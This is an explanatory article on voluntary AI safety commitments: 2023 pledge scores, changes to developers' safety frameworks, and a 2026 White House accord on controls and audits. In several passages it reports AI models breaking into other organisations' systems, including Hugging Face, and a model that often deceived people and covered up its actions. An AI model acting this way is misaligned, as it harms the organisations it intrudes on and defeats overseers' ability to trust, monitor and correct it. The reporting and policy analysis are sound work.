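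| Subject | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and mostly passed by default; the other half averaged 84% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Sharing information with government (one indicator) | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed |

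The figure for model weights comes from the paper's summary. The results section gives 22.9 per cent, but its scores for individual companies fit the summary's lower figure.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models, but none passed the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology and its limits. This pattern resembles the chemical industry's record under Responsible Care, where accidents that cost firms money fell but pollution didn't.

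A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight was to report publicly, so a company could have kept the others without telling anybody. It might also have a good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights, since the details could help someone steal them. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

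Under a literal reading of the pledge, a company also had little to do if it never built a model powerful enough to be covered. The version signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Some signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mainly sell software, and Wang and colleagues think some of the commitments didn't suit companies that largely don't develop models.

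The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

A larger gap is that the study has no comparison to show whether the pledge changed anything. It has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed, such as xAI. Some signatories would surely have tested their models without the pledge.

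### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The study also found that companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent.

These are almost the same finding, because the July signatories were the six companies that now belong to the Forum plus Inflection, which scored 37 per cent. Inflection signed early but did no better than the companies that signed later, so early signing doesn't seem to explain much by itself, though this is evidence from only one company.

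Membership of the Forum may not explain much of the 33-point gap between the two groups either. It directly raised a company's score on one indicator, participation in a forum that shares information about risks, which accounts for about 3 of those points. The Forum has also published technical reports partly meant to help companies keep their commitments. But its entry conditions favour companies that would score well on this rubric whether or not they joined.

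### What the Seoul signatories promised

Of the two main promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024, the promise to publish a safety framework and risk thresholds is easier for outsiders to check, because anybody can look up whether a company has done so. The thresholds were due before a summit in France in early 2025, according to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*.

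The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above those thresholds is much harder to assess. It matters only once a model nears a threshold, and the company itself judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies agreed to get advice on thresholds from others, including their home governments where appropriate, but did not promise to follow it. A developer could therefore keep the promise by raising its threshold.

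In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs how it handles severe risks (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The new version could well be stricter, but outsiders can't judge a company's conduct against a fixed standard when it revises its rules just as its models approach the limits in them.

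### Promises that cost more when rivals don't make them

A developer spends about the same on publishing a safety framework whether or not its competitors publish one. But if it delays a release, each competitor that doesn't delay can take some of its customers.

Suppose a three-month delay costs a developer 2 units in postponed sales if all five of its competitors also wait, plus 3 units for each competitor that doesn't. The delay then costs between 2 and 17 units. If publishing a safety report costs 1 unit regardless of what competitors do, their refusal to cooperate should have little effect on whether the developer publishes its report, but a large effect on whether it delays.

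The 2023 scores can't test this, since none of the eight commitments was a promise to delay. But they show that outsiders are not the only reason for poor results. Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, and a competitor's careless security doesn't make it more expensive for a company to protect its own weights.

The policies that developers write for themselves offer a better test, because some of these policies have included promises to stop.

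The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set safeguards for each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with more disclosure, including public roadmaps for its safety work and regular risk reports. According to PC Gamer, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also provides for outside experts to review risk reports, and it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

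This is close to what the example predicts. Anthropic gave up a promise that becomes harder to keep with each competitor that carries on, and added promises that are about equally hard to keep whatever competitors do. Kaplan's explanation is also more convincing than most companies' stated reasons, because it was awkward for Anthropic to give after years of presenting the promise as one of its strengths. But competition may not have been the only reason. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the old policy's shortcomings over more than two years.

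Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Both versions have an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

**OpenAI.** In April 2025, OpenAI kept its safety requirements but added an exception. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

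- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment in public
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's

The exception quickly drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions are stricter than the critics' short quotations suggest, but they may still let safeguards fall a long way. Suppose OpenAI and two competitors all protect their models at level 10, and an outsider releases a dangerous model at level 4. OpenAI could drop to level 5 and still be more protective than the outsider. If the two competitors had similar exceptions, they could do the same. The condition about overall risk should limit this, but it becomes easier to meet as the outsider's model becomes more dangerous, because the same added risk from OpenAI's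 model is then a smaller share of the total.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is conditional in a broader way than OpenAI's exception, which applies only after a competitor has released something dangerous. Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards do society much less good if only one developer uses them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This wording could apply if competitors never adopt such protocols.

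OpenAI must say so if it uses its exception as written, so any open use is easy to identify. It gave a different reason for its best-documented rule change, in August 2026, citing its own models' abilities and the breach at Hugging Face. Anthropic's change in February is the clearest case of a developer loosening a promise because of its competitors. Anthropic did this by rewriting its policy, which any company can do with a voluntary commitment, whether or not the commitment contains an exception.

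### Developers that stopped anyway

Developers have also paused training without waiting for their competitors. In July 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations' systems, both stopped training new models. They largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Both also said they wanted a coordinated way to slow down, which suggests they didn't think pauses by individual companies were enough.

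On 28 September, the day before the White House accord, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sanger (2026) reported in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had often deceived people and covered up its actions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model", as quoted in NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

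These decisions support Zuckerberg's argument that a company will take the time it needs when it finds a problem. In each case, though, the company stood to lose by carrying on, because its model had a fault that could embarrass it or lead to lawsuits. A promise to pause matters more when a model works and sells well but might be dangerous, and stopping would mostly benefit other people. None of these cases shows what a developer would do in that situation. OpenAI also made its September decision just before its president, Greg Brockman, was due to discuss AI safety with the US president, which may have made caution more attractive than usual.

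Laws have made it harder for developers to drop some of their less demanding promises. GovAI notes that developers' frameworks became a foundation for California's and New York's AI safety laws and for the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the requirements in California and the EU. It said its Preparedness Framework was still the basis for its approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could relax those extra practices in response to a competitor's behaviour, but it would still have to meet its legal duties.

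### What the White House accord contains

The White House accord has no exception based on what competitors do. It is also very short, at 308 words according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article.

Most of the text describes four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed some with the Trump administration's AI task force on 3 December, and CNA reported the White House's account of them:

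| Layer | What each company should have | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' abilities and behaviour in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form by 31 December 2026 |
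| External auditor | An independent assessment of whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive the teams' and auditors' reports and make sure problems are fixed | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates make the accord more useful because outsiders can now tell when a company is late. They also show that the government can make a vague pledge more specific after companies have signed it. But a company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor hasn't examined anything. The auditors will also begin work up to a month before companies must have minimum standards in place, which each company sets for itself.

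The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for companies that break it. It also assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and has no technical standards for what auditors should test, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

The companies also do not have to publish the auditors' findings, which go to the committee of the company's own board. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but the public will have little basis for that confidence unless companies choose to release the reports. The only disclosure due in December is the announcement of a process for internal controls.

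Some accounts make the accord sound stronger than it is. Sanger wrote that the companies had committed to placing outside experts inside their development process, with the power to blow the whistle. The published text provides only for an external auditor or evaluator to carry out independent assessments. The auditor could work inside the company throughout a model's training or visit once afterwards.

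The accord's closing lines state that the companies "are committed to doing this", meaning the controls and audits, which is a promise, though a loosely worded one. Critics have sometimes made the accord sound weaker. A former official on the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks objected in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. On this reading, they firmly promised only to meet regularly about standards.

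Sanger compares the accord to the 2023 commitments, and neither is stronger in every respect. The 2023 signatories promised to have outside experts test their models, but not to let an auditor check whether the company's safety controls worked, or to make a board committee responsible for fixing faults. They also promised to report publicly on their models' abilities, limitations and safety tests, which the accord doesn't require. Wang and colleagues note that nobody cancelled the 2023 commitments when the government changed, so Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI arguably still have to publish those reports, whereas xAI never promised to.

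### Whether weak terms bought wide membership

Meta and xAI signed the accord, although Meta had rejected the EU code and xAI had accepted only one of its chapters. One explanation is that the accord required less of them.

Zuckerberg's part in drafting the accord supports this, since he wanted terms that the whole industry could accept. That meant leaving out whatever the most reluctant companies would refuse, and his own company was among them.

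The Paris call, by comparison, has firmer terms. BetaKit reported that its signatories agreed to independent testing and shutdowns, to give early warnings, and to disclose their models' abilities and risks. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta and Google didn't.

AI Central argues that the accord "asks for less than any of them had publicly demanded". That is fair to say of Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for a slower pace and for independent evaluators inside companies, but wrong about Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed new regulation. The accord may have been more than those two companies wanted a month earlier.

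The accord's weak terms don't fully explain which companies signed it, however. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, even though they had accepted the whole EU code, which is much more demanding.

Trump may also have limited how strict the terms could be. Earlier on the day of the signing, he promised that the government wouldn't restrict AI development or support calls for "guardrails", according to NEPM. Administration officials helped to shape the text before the companies met him, Stan reported, citing Politico. A tougher accord without Meta might have had no better chance of getting his signature. Because Meta and the White House both wanted few restrictions, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the accord's weakness.

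The value of the wider membership depends on whether the accord changes what the signatories do. NEPM reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously promised to. AI Central claims that all of them already had all four layers. If so, even perfect compliance would add nothing to safety, whether three companies signed or six. The accord would add most at a company that didn't already let an outsider check its controls.

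A broad agreement with weak terms could still become stronger. The companies have promised to keep meeting, and they wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". But this can be slow. Under Responsible Care, the chemical industry took 16 years to require outside certification, and researchers then found no clear benefit from it.

### What supporters and critics think

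David Sacks, who had helped persuade Trump to drop the May order, praised the accord. He argued that companies were accepting responsibility for their products and adding internal controls and external audits. He thought this was much better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Sanger is sceptical of the accord but agrees that international agreements take years. The Biden administration needed about 18 months to get China to agree to a single sentence about keeping humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

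Others gave more limited support. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. National Law Review found the external audits the most interesting part, because developers know things about their systems that regulators don't, and detailed government rules could soon become outdated. Banks and public companies already use independent audits for similar reasons, but those audits usually have detailed standards and legal consequences, which the accord lacks.

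The most common criticism is that the companies can assess their own work. The Sydney law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that companies could decide for themselves what safety means, and called the accord "deeply unimpressive" (MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026)). Tom Wheeler made much the same objection in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026). An external audit only partly addresses this, because the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended. Even a good audit may not reveal that the controls target the wrong dangers.

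Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the Biden administration had recognised that voluntary pledges wouldn't be enough and had followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Buchanan thinks the case for government action has become stronger as AI has improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. His point about the race fits the models discussed earlier, since a company can carry out all four layers of the accord without slowing down.

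Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). AI Central also quotes her, but warns that turning the four layers into law would burden smaller developers, a concern critics raised about SAFA. Both problems could occur, because a rule can do little to restrain a large company and still be expensive for a small one.

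The accord might have more legal force than its text suggests. Londono argues that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the companies' public promises, though he finds the government's own role unclear. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over how they disclose and contain their models' misbehaviour. Loose wording would make such a case difficult, because it is harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust" than that it never hired an auditor. The December deadlines may therefore be easier for the FTC to enforce than the accord.

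Even a company that keeps its promises can have an unsafe model. Sanger points out that the warning systems developers built after 2023 failed during the summer of 2026, by the companies' own account, and that the companies discovered nearly all of the incidents afterwards. Common Dreams cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were together investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of these may be minor, but the number suggests that a company can test its models as promised and still lose track of what they do.

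The signatories named one result that outsiders could measure: their models should not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. A count of such incidents at each company, before and after the accord, would be better evidence of its effect than a list of the auditors they hired. The count would be of little use unless companies reported incidents in the same way, and the accord doesn't require them to report any.
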